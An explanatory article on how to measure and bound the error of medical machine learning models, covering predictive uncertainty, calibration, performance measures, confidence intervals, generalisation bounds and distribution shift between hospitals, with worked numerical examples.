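# Knowing the error of a machine learning result in medicine

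## What it means to know the error of a prediction

A machine learning model in medicine is a mathematical function that takes in information about a patient and returns a diagnosis, a probability, a score or a passage of text. Its developers choose the general form of the function. During training, a computer sets the function's adjustable numbers, called parameters, so that the outputs fit the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. The parameters usually stay fixed after training, and clinicians apply the model to patients whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

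Some of these models are small, such as QRISK3, a formula that British general practitioners use to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease when deciding whether to offer statins. Others are deep neural networks that classify scans or write advice. Most return only an answer. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that a typical model gives one best guess of a patient's risk, without showing how far off it might be.

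### Three kinds of error

Error can mean how far off the prediction for one patient might be, how far off the model is on average over many patients, or how far off the test's estimate of that average might be. These are different numbers, and a small value for one is little evidence that the others are small.

Predictive uncertainty is how likely a single output is to be wrong, or how far off it may be. CRASH, a tool for patients with traumatic brain injury, is unusual in displaying it. For a hypothetical 54-year-old in the article by Riley and colleagues, CRASH gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. IMPACT, another tool for such patients, shows only a risk estimate, without an interval.

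The 59% and the interval around it describe different kinds of uncertainty. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) explains that a probability near 50% already means the outcome could go either way, while the spread around it shows how unstable the probability itself is. Kompa and colleagues measured that spread with the bootstrap, a method that draws many new datasets at random from the original one and trains a new model on each. Across 1,000 such models of heart disease, one patient had a mean risk of 55% with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points, and another had a mean risk of 65% with a standard deviation of 15.3 points. A doctor would want more information about the second patient before acting.

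Much of this instability comes from small datasets. Riley and colleagues built two models of the same kind to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and the other from a random 500 of them. For one patient, the model built from 500 patients predicted a risk of 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. A bootstrap interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling these patients rather than others from the same population. If the data do not represent the patients a hospital treats, the interval can be narrow and wrong.

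Generalisation error is the average error a model makes on new cases drawn from the population it is meant for. Let f(X) be the output for a patient with data X, let Y be the truth, and let L be a loss that scores the mismatch, for instance 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. Then

generalisation error = E[ L( f(X), Y ) ]

where E stands for the average over the whole population. It describes a model in a particular population, so the same model can have a low generalisation error in one hospital and a high one in the next.

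Nobody can compute that average directly, because it includes patients who have not fallen ill yet. Developers estimate it on a test set, a group of patients whose records they did not use for training. If a model misdiagnoses 20 of 200 test patients, the estimated error rate is 10%, but a model with a somewhat lower or higher true error rate could have made the same number of errors by chance. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, here from about 7% to 15%.

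A larger test set only narrows the confidence interval around the error rate. After testing on 20,000 patients, a hospital would know the 10% error rate almost exactly, but the model would still misdiagnose one patient in ten, and the hospital could not tell from the error rate which one. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* also reports that, in deep vein thrombosis, models with similar average performance gave widely varying predictions for the same person. In *Tackling prediction uncertainty in machine learning for healthcare*, Chua, Kim and colleagues (2023) therefore want users to have both a model's general accuracy and the degree of confidence in each prediction.

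### A measurement and its uncertainty

Metrology, the science of measurement, has had written rules on reporting uncertainty since the 1990s. They come from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body run by eight international organisations, including the federation of clinical chemistry. According to JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the core of a set of guides known as the GUM, a measurement result is complete only with a statement of its uncertainty.

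The committee also distinguishes error from uncertainty. An error is the difference between a result and the true value, and nobody can know it exactly, because that would require knowing the true value. Uncertainty is the spread of values that could reasonably be attributed to the thing measured, and a laboratory can estimate it from evidence. The error of a risk score cannot be known exactly either. After six months, a doctor will learn whether the CRASH patient died or became disabled, but cannot tell from that one outcome whether 59% was the right figure.

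Whether a model's output counts as a measurement is debatable. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) allows for measurements that are essentially computational. Mark Levene's *Uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence and machine learning* treats the output of an AI system as the result of a complex measurement that depends on its inputs. Levene works at the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards. The laboratory takes the same view in *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which describes a reliable, quantitative statement of uncertainty as fundamental to trusting a prediction.

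These rules fit diagnoses badly, however, because a diagnosis such as atrial fibrillation is a category and can't have a plus-or-minus range. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, note that neither the GUM nor the official vocabulary of metrology defines uncertainty for categories without a natural order. They propose that a model should give a probability for every possible class, and that these probabilities should express uncertainty as a standard deviation or an interval does for a length or a mass. The proposal is only as good as the probabilities, so someone has to check them.

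JCGM lists ISO 15189, the standard for medical laboratories, among the standards that require an evaluation of measurement uncertainty. A hospital laboratory's creatinine measurement falls under this standard. When a prediction model uses that measurement to estimate a patient's risk of kidney failure, the estimate usually comes without a statement of its uncertainty.

*The need for uncertainty quantification in machine-assisted medical decision making* (Begoli, Bhattacharya and Kusnezov, 2019) called for medical AI to develop a formal discipline of uncertainty like the one that grew up around nuclear weapons. Supercomputer simulations have replaced physical tests of those weapons, and the people responsible need to know how far to trust the simulations. Begoli said in an interview with his employer, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, that the main obstacle to doing the same in medicine is a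 lack of theory. Nuclear physicists have equations that predict how a system should behave before anyone observes it, and deep learning has no equivalent. The comparison is therefore a better argument for developing such a discipline in medicine than for any particular way of doing so.

Kompa and colleagues argue that a model should be able to return "I don't know", just as a physician asks a colleague about an unusual case. They found that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way of doing so. In one of their examples, a model trained to locate organs on ordinary MRI scans is given a scan of a patient with mirrored organs. The model should report high uncertainty, and a person should check the scan. Both groups base their case on reasoning and on practice in other fields. Neither tested whether patients fare better when a model reports its uncertainty.

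### Measures of performance

Ten invented patients are enough to show how the usual measures work. A model has estimated each patient's risk of a condition, and doctors have since established who had it.

| Patient | Predicted risk (p) | Condition (y) | (p − y)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | no (0) | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.1 | no (0) | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.2 | no (0) | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.2 | yes (1) | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.4 | no (0) | 0.16 |
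| 6 | 0.6 | no (0) | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.7 | yes (1) | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.8 | no (0) | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.8 | yes (1) | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.9 | yes (1) | 0.01 |

Someone must choose a cut-off to turn risks into alarms. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model flags patients 6 to 10. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here three of four (75%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, here four of six (67%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here three of five (60%).

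*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* warns that positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. If a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill, it produces 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so half of its alarms are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 are ill, it produces 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and its positive predictive value falls from 50% to 8%. Accuracy is even more misleading when a condition is rare, since a model that called everybody in this second group healthy would be right 99% of the time.

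Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have a condition above those who do not. Measuring it does not require a cut-off. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it, with a tie counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, four patients with the condition and six without it make 24 pairs. If the patient with the condition scores higher in 18 of those pairs and ties in two, the AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79.

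A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the event. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes levels of strictness. The loosest requires only that the average predicted risk match the overall event rate. A stricter level plots predicted against observed risk along the whole scale, and the paper mentions a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise curve. The strictest requires the risk to be right for every combination of patient characteristics, which the paper calls utopian. In practice, calibration is a property of groups. A model can give a 20% risk to everyone in a group where half the patients have a true risk of 5% and half a true risk of 35%, and still be calibrated. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*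 (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) found that developers had assessed calibration for only 32% of 56 models in clinical use.

Two formulas compress these properties into one number. The Brier score is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The last column of the table adds up to 2.00, so the Brier score for the ten patients is 0.20, where lower is better. This is only modestly better than the 0.24 that a model would score by giving every patient the average risk of 0.4.

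Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts patients into groups by predicted risk and compares the average prediction in each group with what happened there:

ECE = Σ (n_g / n) × | average predicted risk in group g − share of group g with the condition |

where n_g is the number of patients in group g. Splitting the ten patients at 0.5 gives two groups. In the lower one the average prediction is 0.20, and one patient in five had the condition, so the gap is zero. In the upper group the average prediction is 0.76 against an observed 0.60, a gap of 0.16. Each group holds half the patients, and the ECE is 0.08.

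That figure depends on the grouping. With four groups of equal width (up to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), the same ten predictions have an ECE of 0.16, twice as high. The model that gives everyone 0.4 has an ECE of zero, although its AUROC is 0.5, which means it is useless for telling patients apart. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and assesses whether each is "proper", meaning that its expected value is best when the model gives the correct probabilities. The Brier score is proper. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and is popular in computer science, is not. It is also the only one of the 32 measures that fails both this test and the review's other test, which concerns the consequences of wrong decisions.

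### Uncertainty that more data can and cannot reduce

Even a perfect model would have a Brier score above zero. Let q be a patient's true risk, given everything the model takes in. A prediction of p then has an expected squared error of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is zero when the predicted risk p equals the true risk q. The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the model. For a patient with a true risk of 20%, it is 0.16. Researchers call this remaining uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance. Uncertainty about whether p equals q is called epistemic because it comes from lack of knowledge, and in the textbook account it shrinks as training data accumulate.

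Bilson and colleagues trace the doubt in a classification to five sources: measurement errors and wrong labels in the training data, inputs that may not suffice to determine the class, a possibly unsuitable type of model, parameters that are only estimates, and imprecise measurements of the new patient. They regard only the insufficiency of the inputs as inherent to the task. The distinction between this inherent (aleatoric) doubt and epistemic doubt is appealing in practice because it suggests that a hospital can reduce epistemic doubt, but not aleatoric doubt, by collecting data from more patients.

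The division between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is not fixed, because it depends on the model's inputs. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, acknowledges that measuring an additional feature can shrink "irreducible" uncertainty. Two 60-year-old men with the same chest pain get the same prediction from a model that uses only age, sex and symptoms, but a blood test for heart damage may distinguish them.

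*Position* (2025), a critique of the dichotomy between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, uses a case like the following to show that accepted definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. Suppose the evidence has ruled out all but two models, and these two make opposite predictions with complete certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it depends on how many models remain plausible.

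Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that the usual measure and the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. In the proof, all training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. In a second region, the label equals a hidden bit, about which data from the first region carry no information. A prediction for the second region therefore has exactly one bit of uncertainty. This uncertainty is epistemic because knowing the hidden bit would remove it, but no amount of data from the first region reduces it, while one observation from the second removes it completely. A medical counterpart would be a model trained only on adults and applied to children, where some fact about children leaves no trace in adult records. Young also shows that a small share of the right data helps little, since a few thousand records carry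 almost no information about the missing group if only one record in 10,000 comes from it. A hospital can therefore judge whether more data would help only after specifying where the data would come from.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the existing discussion is incoherent because researchers use two words, "aleatoric" and "epistemic", for more than two distinct quantities. The paper proposes starting from the decision at hand. It defines uncertainty as the loss a person should expect after taking the best action available, given what that person believes. Two people with the same beliefs can then face different amounts of uncertainty if they have different decisions to make.

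### When an error changes the treatment

Medicine has long had a simple model of such a decision. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, who compared the expected value of treating a patient with that of not treating. Let p be the probability of disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment gains B with probability p and costs H with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile when

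pB > (1 − p)H, which is the same as p > H / (H + B)

If needed treatment does nine times as much good as needless treatment does harm, then H = 1, B = 9 and the threshold is 1/10, so a doctor who accepts those values should treat everyone whose risk exceeds 10%. The expected loss from the better choice is also highest at a 10% risk, where it is 0.9 units, compared with 0.5 units at a 50% risk. By the standard of Bickford Smith and colleagues, the patient at 10% is therefore the hard case in this decision, although a 50% risk looks more uncertain.

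Suppose model A is well calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.80. Model B ranks patients better, with an AUROC of 0.85, but overestimates every low risk by 10 percentage points. A patient whose true risk is 0.1% receives a prediction of 10.1% from model B, which is above the threshold, and gets the treatment. Among 1,000 such patients, one has the disease, so treating them all brings 9 units of benefit and 999 units of harm. These patients would not be treated under model A, despite its lower AUROC.

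The AUROC can stay the same, since it depends only on the order of the scores, and adding 10 percentage points to every low risk can leave that order intact. The Brier score barely changes, because the shift from 0.1% to 10.1% adds only 0.01 to a patient's expected squared error. A shift from 50% to 60% adds the same amount but changes nobody's treatment. This illustrates the title of *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. The remedy for model B is recalibration, which means adjusting a finished model's probabilities to match observed frequencies.

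Two models can have similar AUROCs even when one of them overestimates risk. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study that validated two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in two million British patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the 20% risk threshold traditionally used for intervention at the time, QRISK2-2011 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would have selected 206.

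Instability in a single prediction can also change a decision. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The fitted model puts his risk at 5.1%, which is above his threshold, but the average risk across bootstrapped models is 4.7%, which is below it. They prefer the average, and the threshold calculation supports this choice because expected benefit is linear in risk and so depends only on the mean of the plausible risks. The spread of those risks matters when deciding whether to seek more information first. How much spread is tolerable depends on the threshold. For statins with a threshold of 10%, *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* suggests that an interval from 30% to 95% may be acceptable, because every value in it leads to the same prescription, while the narrower interval from 5% to 30%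 may not be.

People disagree about whether patients should see such intervals. Opponents argue that a 30% risk already expresses uncertainty, and that adding a range complicates a conversation many people already find hard. An international group that sets standards for patient decision aids urges caution because this kind of uncertainty may be distressing and difficult to understand. But a member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, saw making patients aware of the uncertainty as an ethical duty. The member recalled hearing of a "70% chance of survival" and later wondering how reliable the figure could have been. Riley and colleagues want uncertainty quantified for every model, but would leave the decision to share it to the consultation. They imagine two men with the same estimated risk of prostate cancer, 0.5%, and the same interval, 0.1% to 10%. A man of 85 with several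 other illnesses might reasonably decide against further tests, while a healthy man of 40 might ask for another.

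## What mathematics can say about error on new patients

A model's generalisation error is its expected loss, E[L(f(X), Y)], over a population of patients. Mathematics can bound the difference between this error and the error rate measured on a sample. The bound is simple if the sample was drawn at random from that population and was not used to build the model. If either condition fails, the bound becomes loose or disappears.

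### Error on the training data

The error on the training patients is the easiest to measure, because developers know those patients' outcomes, but it underestimates the error on new patients. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) describes it as a biased estimate, because the choice of model depended on the same data. Training favours models that do well on these patients, and some models do well by luck.

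Suppose 1,000 models diagnose 20 patients by tossing coins. Each is right half the time on average, but there is a 72% chance that at least one of them gets 17 or more patients right. A developer who kept that model would report an accuracy of at least 85%, but the model would be right half the time on new patients.

The same bias affects any selection by training error. Let R(h) be the generalisation error of a model h, and R̂(h) its error rate on the training data. If training selects ĥ, the candidate with the lowest R̂, then

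E[R̂(ĥ)] = E[min R̂(h)] ≤ min R(h) ≤ E[R(ĥ)]

The lowest training error among the candidates is never higher than the training error of the truly best candidate, which on average equals that candidate's generalisation error. So the candidate with the lowest training error has, on average, a training error no higher than its own generalisation error. This argument does not determine the size of the gap.

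### Error on a test set

On patients who played no part in training, the measured error rate is unbiased, and only chance separates it from the truth. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the effect of chance. Let R̂ now be the share of n independent test patients whom a finished model misdiagnoses, and R its generalisation error. Then

P( |R̂ − R| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

The proof takes the exponential of the deviation, which turns a sum over patients into a product of n independent factors. If Lᵢ is the loss for patient i and lies between 0 and 1, then E[exp(s(Lᵢ − R))] is at most exp(s²/8) for any s. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can far exceed its average, then gives P(R̂ − R ≥ t) ≤ exp(ns²/8 − nst). Setting s = 4t minimizes the right-hand side, giving exp(−2nt²). The same bound holds for deviations in the other direction, and adding the two bounds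 gives the factor of 2.

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to equal 0.05:

2 exp(−2nt²) = 0.05, which gives t = √( ln(40) / (2n) )

The true error therefore lies within about 0.14 of the measured error for 100 test patients, 0.04 for 1,000 and 0.014 for 10,000. Shrinking the margin tenfold requires a hundred times as many patients. The margin does not depend on the type of model, so it is the same for a formula with five variables as for a network with a billion parameters.

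The margin of error depends on the number of patients used to calculate the measure. Sensitivity is calculated only from patients with the condition. In a test set of 1,000 patients with a prevalence of 3%, that is 30 people, which gives a margin of 0.25. If the model flags 27 of the 30, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the inequality allows a true sensitivity as low as 65%. A margin of 0.04 would require about 33,000 patients at this prevalence. Positive predictive value is calculated only from the patients the model flags, so its margin depends on their number.

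### Narrower intervals

Hoeffding's inequality gives wide intervals because it allows for the largest possible scatter, which occurs at an error rate of 50%. Other methods use the observed error rate. The Clopper–Pearson interval, usually called exact, is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. It contains every true error rate at which the chance of seeing at least as many errors as were observed, and the chance of seeing at most as many, are both at least 2.5%. Wilson's interval approximates the binomial distribution with a normal curve.

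The percentile bootstrap resamples the test set thousands of times, so that some patients appear twice in a given resample and others not at all, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting error rates. The model stays fixed, unlike in the bootstrap that Kompa and colleagues used.

| Errors in test set | Hoeffding | Exact | Wilson | Percentile bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 200 | 0.4–19.6% | 6.2–15.0% | 6.6–14.9% | 6.0–14.5% |
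| 3 of 30 | 0–34.8% | 2.1–26.5% | 3.5–25.6% | 0–23.3% |
| 0 of 100 | 0–13.6% | 0–3.6% | 0–3.7% | 0–0% |

The bootstrap fails in the last row because no resample can contain an error that the test set lacks. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n serves as an approximate 95% upper limit on p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They credit it to Hanley and give it for n above 30. By this rule, a model that missed none of 60 strokes could still be missing one in 20. The 3/n limit is one-sided, so it is slightly lower than the exact 3.6% in the table.

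### How often the intervals contain the truth

Nobody knows the true performance of a real model, so checking an interval's coverage requires a population where it is known. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, built such populations from real results. They used 12 classification tasks, including some on skin images, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina, and 12 segmentation tasks, in which a model outlines an organ, tumour or blood vessel. With 19 models for each group of tasks, they had 456 combinations of model and task.

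For each combination they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's results and treated it as the whole population. They then drew test sets of 10 to 250 cases, or up to 5,000 cases for some measures, usually with 10,000 sets at each size. They computed an interval from every test set and calculated the percentage of intervals that contained the true value, which should be 95% for a good 95% method.

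With ten cases, Wilson's interval for accuracy contained the true value close to 95% of the time in the median combination. Coverage was 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for BCa, a bootstrap variant that corrects for bias and skew. These differences hardly mattered above 25 cases. The exact interval had coverage above 95%, so it was wider than necessary. For the average overlap between a model's outline and the reference outline, Hoeffding intervals were typically more than three times as wide as bootstrap intervals.

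An interval with good coverage can still be too wide to be useful. With ten cases, the typical interval for a classification measure was about 0.5 wide, such as from 45% to 95%. Narrowing it to 0.1 took about 250 cases for classification and about 50 for segmentation, probably because an outlined image contains information from thousands of pixels, while a classified image is only right or wrong. A width of 0.05 took about 1,000 cases for balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each class, and more than 1,000 for the AUROC. By comparison, half of the segmentation papers at a large imaging conference in 2023 tested on 62 cases or fewer, and many imaging papers give no interval.

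The worst failures came from rare classes. With 50 test cases and the percentile bootstrap, every serious shortfall in coverage for accuracy occurred in a dataset with unequal class sizes, as did 18 of the 23 serious shortfalls for balanced accuracy. BCa, the default bootstrap method in the widely used software library SciPy, had worse coverage for a median as the test set grew. André and colleagues recommend the percentile bootstrap as the most robust choice across settings, though it is not the best in every one.

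Their populations are smoothed copies of existing test sets, so any kind of patient missing from the original data is also missing from the "truth". They also drew cases independently, while real test sets often contain several images of the same patient. These images partly repeat one another, so an interval that treats them as separate patients will generally be too narrow.

### Bounds computed from the training data

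If only 300 patients with a rare disease have usable records, every patient kept for testing leaves one fewer for training. Theorists have therefore looked since the 1970s for ways to put an upper limit on the generalisation error using the training data alone.

The classical approach, uniform convergence, is to find a margin that holds for all candidate models at once, so that it also holds for whichever one training selects. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, derives the simplest version from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. The union bound states that the chance of at least one of M failures is at most M times the chance of a single failure. With 95% confidence, every one of M candidates then satisfies

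R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(40M) / (2n) )

This works for small models. A risk score that gives each of ten yes-or-no findings 0, 1, 2 or 3 points, with a fixed cut-off, has 4¹⁰ possible versions, or about a million. With 1,000 training patients the margin is 0.09, about twice what a test set of the same size would give.

The formula gives no useful limit for a neural network. A small network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible versions. With 10,000 training patients, the margin is about 33, so the formula guarantees only an error rate below 3,300%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, which *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) defines as an upper limit above the largest possible value of the loss.

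More refined ways of counting, such as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, are based only on how many different ways a class of models can label a finite sample. But deep networks can fit random labels perfectly, an experimental result that *Conjugate Learning Theory* also describes. If a network can fit labels set by coin tosses, one of its possible versions has a training error of zero and a true error of 50%. A margin that holds for every version must then be at least 50 percentage points, even though the same kind of network may do very well when trained on real labels.

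The same problem arises when developers leave a model's parameters alone and search for the best prompt instead. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that there are enough possible prompts to make standard bounds vacuous when data are few. For prompts of 100 tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000, and 1,000 labelled cases, the formula above gives a margin of 0.74.

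PAC-Bayes theory replaces the count of models with a measure of how much training has changed. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a probability distribution P over possible models. Training produces another distribution, Q, concentrated on models that fit the data. With 95% confidence,

E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[R̂(h)] + √( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(40√n) ) / (2n) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), is zero if Q equals P and grows as training settles on more specific parameter values. With 60,000 training cases, a divergence of 5,000 adds 0.20 to the training error, and one of 50,000 adds 0.65. Tight bounds therefore need networks that still work with noise added to their parameters, because Q can then stay broad and close to P.

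The bound applies to an unusual, randomised model that draws fresh parameters from Q for every prediction, so the same patient could receive different answers on two days. Other bounds apply to compressed networks or networks with rounded parameters, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) warns that these bounds may not hold for the original network.

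### How far the newer bounds have come

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound on the error of a randomised network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The bound guaranteed an error of at most about 17%, and the measured error was about 2.5%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reduced the guarantee to about 2.3% in 2021. Recent work has moved to unmodified networks and harder images.

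Bazinet and colleagues use a simpler stand-in model h for which a good bound exists. The original network f can be wrong only where h is wrong or where the two disagree, so

R(f) ≤ R(h) + P( f(X) ≠ h(X) )

Estimating how often they disagree takes new cases but no diagnoses, which makes the data much cheaper.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, use a stand-in that needs no training of its own. They split the training data into five parts and retrain the network five times, leaving out one part each time. They then classify each left-out image by a vote among the training images whose representations in the network's last internal layer are most similar to its own. The bound adds together how often this vote is wrong, how often it disagrees with the retrained network, and how often the retrained and final networks disagree. For the network ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10,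 a collection of small photographs in ten classes, these rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. They sum to 8.7%, and allowing for chance raises the guaranteed bound to 12.4%.

| Images | Work | Measured error | Guaranteed maximum | Type of network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Dziugaite and Roy | about 2.5% | about 17% | randomised |
| MNIST | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | about 1.4% | about 2.3% | randomised |
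| CIFAR-10 | Bazinet and colleagues | 5.8% | 17.4% | unmodified |
| CIFAR-10 | Göring and colleagues | 4.3% | 12.4% | unmodified |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Göring and colleagues | 19.4% | 44.6% | unmodified |

This is progress on the theoretical question of why networks with more parameters than training cases generalise at all, but it is much less useful to a hospital. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to CIFAR-10's 10,000 labelled test images limits the error of the same ResNet-50 to 5.7%, less than half the 12.4%. Göring and colleagues place their proof close to the tradition of testing on held-out data. They say the main risk is that people will trust the guarantee too much, since it covers classification error but not fairness, robustness or safety in use.

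*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) obtained non-vacuous bounds for language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Earlier non-vacuous bounds covered only compressed versions of GPT-2, which produced ungrammatical text. These bounds apply to how well a model predicts the next token of text and do not limit how often its medical advice is wrong.

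### Using a test set more than once

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the model was final before anyone looked at the test results. If a team fixes 1,000 models in advance and tests them all on the same 1,000 patients, the union bound gives a margin of 0.07 for every model, compared with 0.04 for a single one. If developers instead look at a result, change the model and test again, the test set gradually becomes training data. According to the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the guarantee becomes vacuous once the number of such rounds reaches the number of test cases.

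Coin-tossing models show how this can happen. Suppose a developer has 1,000 test patients, half of them ill, and 501 models that guess at random. The developer reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50% on these patients, then combines all 501 by majority vote. The vote will be right for about 71% of the test patients and 50% of new patients.

In practice, developers seem to do far less damage than this. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes new test sets that researchers collected for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, by closely following the original procedures. Models generally scored lower on the new images, but those that had done better on the old test set also did better on the new one. Repeated testing had caused little or no overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and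 final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Competitors could check their progress repeatedly against the test set used for the public ranking, while a separate test set, used once, decided the final ranking. The hundred-odd competitions showed little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Reusing a test set may cause more overfitting in medicine than on ImageNet. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes, and *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that a large number of classes makes overfitting harder. A medical test set with two classes and a few hundred patients has neither advantage. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a method that provably allows many rounds of testing by limiting what each round reveals about the test patients. Kaggle takes the simpler precaution of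 keeping a second test set that nobody opens until the model is final.

### When the new patients differ

A perfect test at hospital A measures the error at hospital A. For the error at hospital B, the best-known result is the bound in Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any yes-or-no model h in a given class,

R_B(h) ≤ R_A(h) + ½d + λ

Here ½d is the largest difference between the hospitals in how often two models of the class disagree. The model h* has the lowest sum of errors at hospitals A and B, and λ is that sum.

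At hospital B, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so R_B(h) is at most R_B(h*) plus their rate of disagreement at B. That rate is at most ½d higher than at A. At A they can disagree only if one of them is wrong, which happens at most R_A(h) + R_A(h*) of the time. Adding these up proves the bound. If a model has an error of 5% at A, ½d is 0.10 and λ is 0.04, its error at B is at most 19%.

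Hospitals can estimate d without diagnoses by training a classifier to distinguish A's patients from B's. But with a flexible class of models, the result may be useless. If B's scanner leaves a faint mark on every image, a deep network can separate the hospitals perfectly, and ½d can approach 1 even if the mark is unrelated to any diagnosis.

The larger obstacle is λ, because computing it requires B's diagnoses. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as the relevant case, meaning that some model works well in both places. This is an assumption about B that records without diagnoses cannot confirm.

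No method can remove the need for such an assumption. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even with perfect knowledge of hospital A and of the inputs at B, the accuracy of an arbitrary model at B can be identified only if the assumptions also determine how inputs relate to diagnoses there.

Suppose a model flags every patient who has a certain finding. At hospital A, 10% of patients are ill, and the model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, so it flags 180 of every 1,000 patients and misclassifies 100. At hospital B, it flags 500 of every 1,000. This could be label shift, where the illness is more common at B but the finding still appears in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. It could also be covariate shift, where the finding is more common for some other reason but half of the patients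 who have it are ill, as at A.

| Explanation at hospital B | Ill patients per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 500 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 10% |
| Covariate shift | 256 | 250 | 250 | 6 | 26% |

Both explanations fit everything the hospital can see without diagnoses, and a method that is right under one is wrong under the other. If the finding could also have a different meaning at B, any error rate from 0% to 100% would be possible. More records without diagnoses would not help. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) illustrates this with two populations that differ only in how the labels relate to the inputs. The same limit applies to prediction sets, which list several possible diagnoses with a stated error rate. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, without labels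 from the new population, these sets can be both valid and efficient for every class only under an assumption about how labels depend on inputs.

### Estimates that rest on an assumption

Some methods estimate error without new diagnoses, but each depends on an assumption about the shift. Importance weighting, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes, gives more weight to the patients at A who resemble those at B and recomputes the error. If patients over 80 are three times as common at B, each one at A counts three times. The result is correct under covariate shift, as long as A has patients of every kind found at B.

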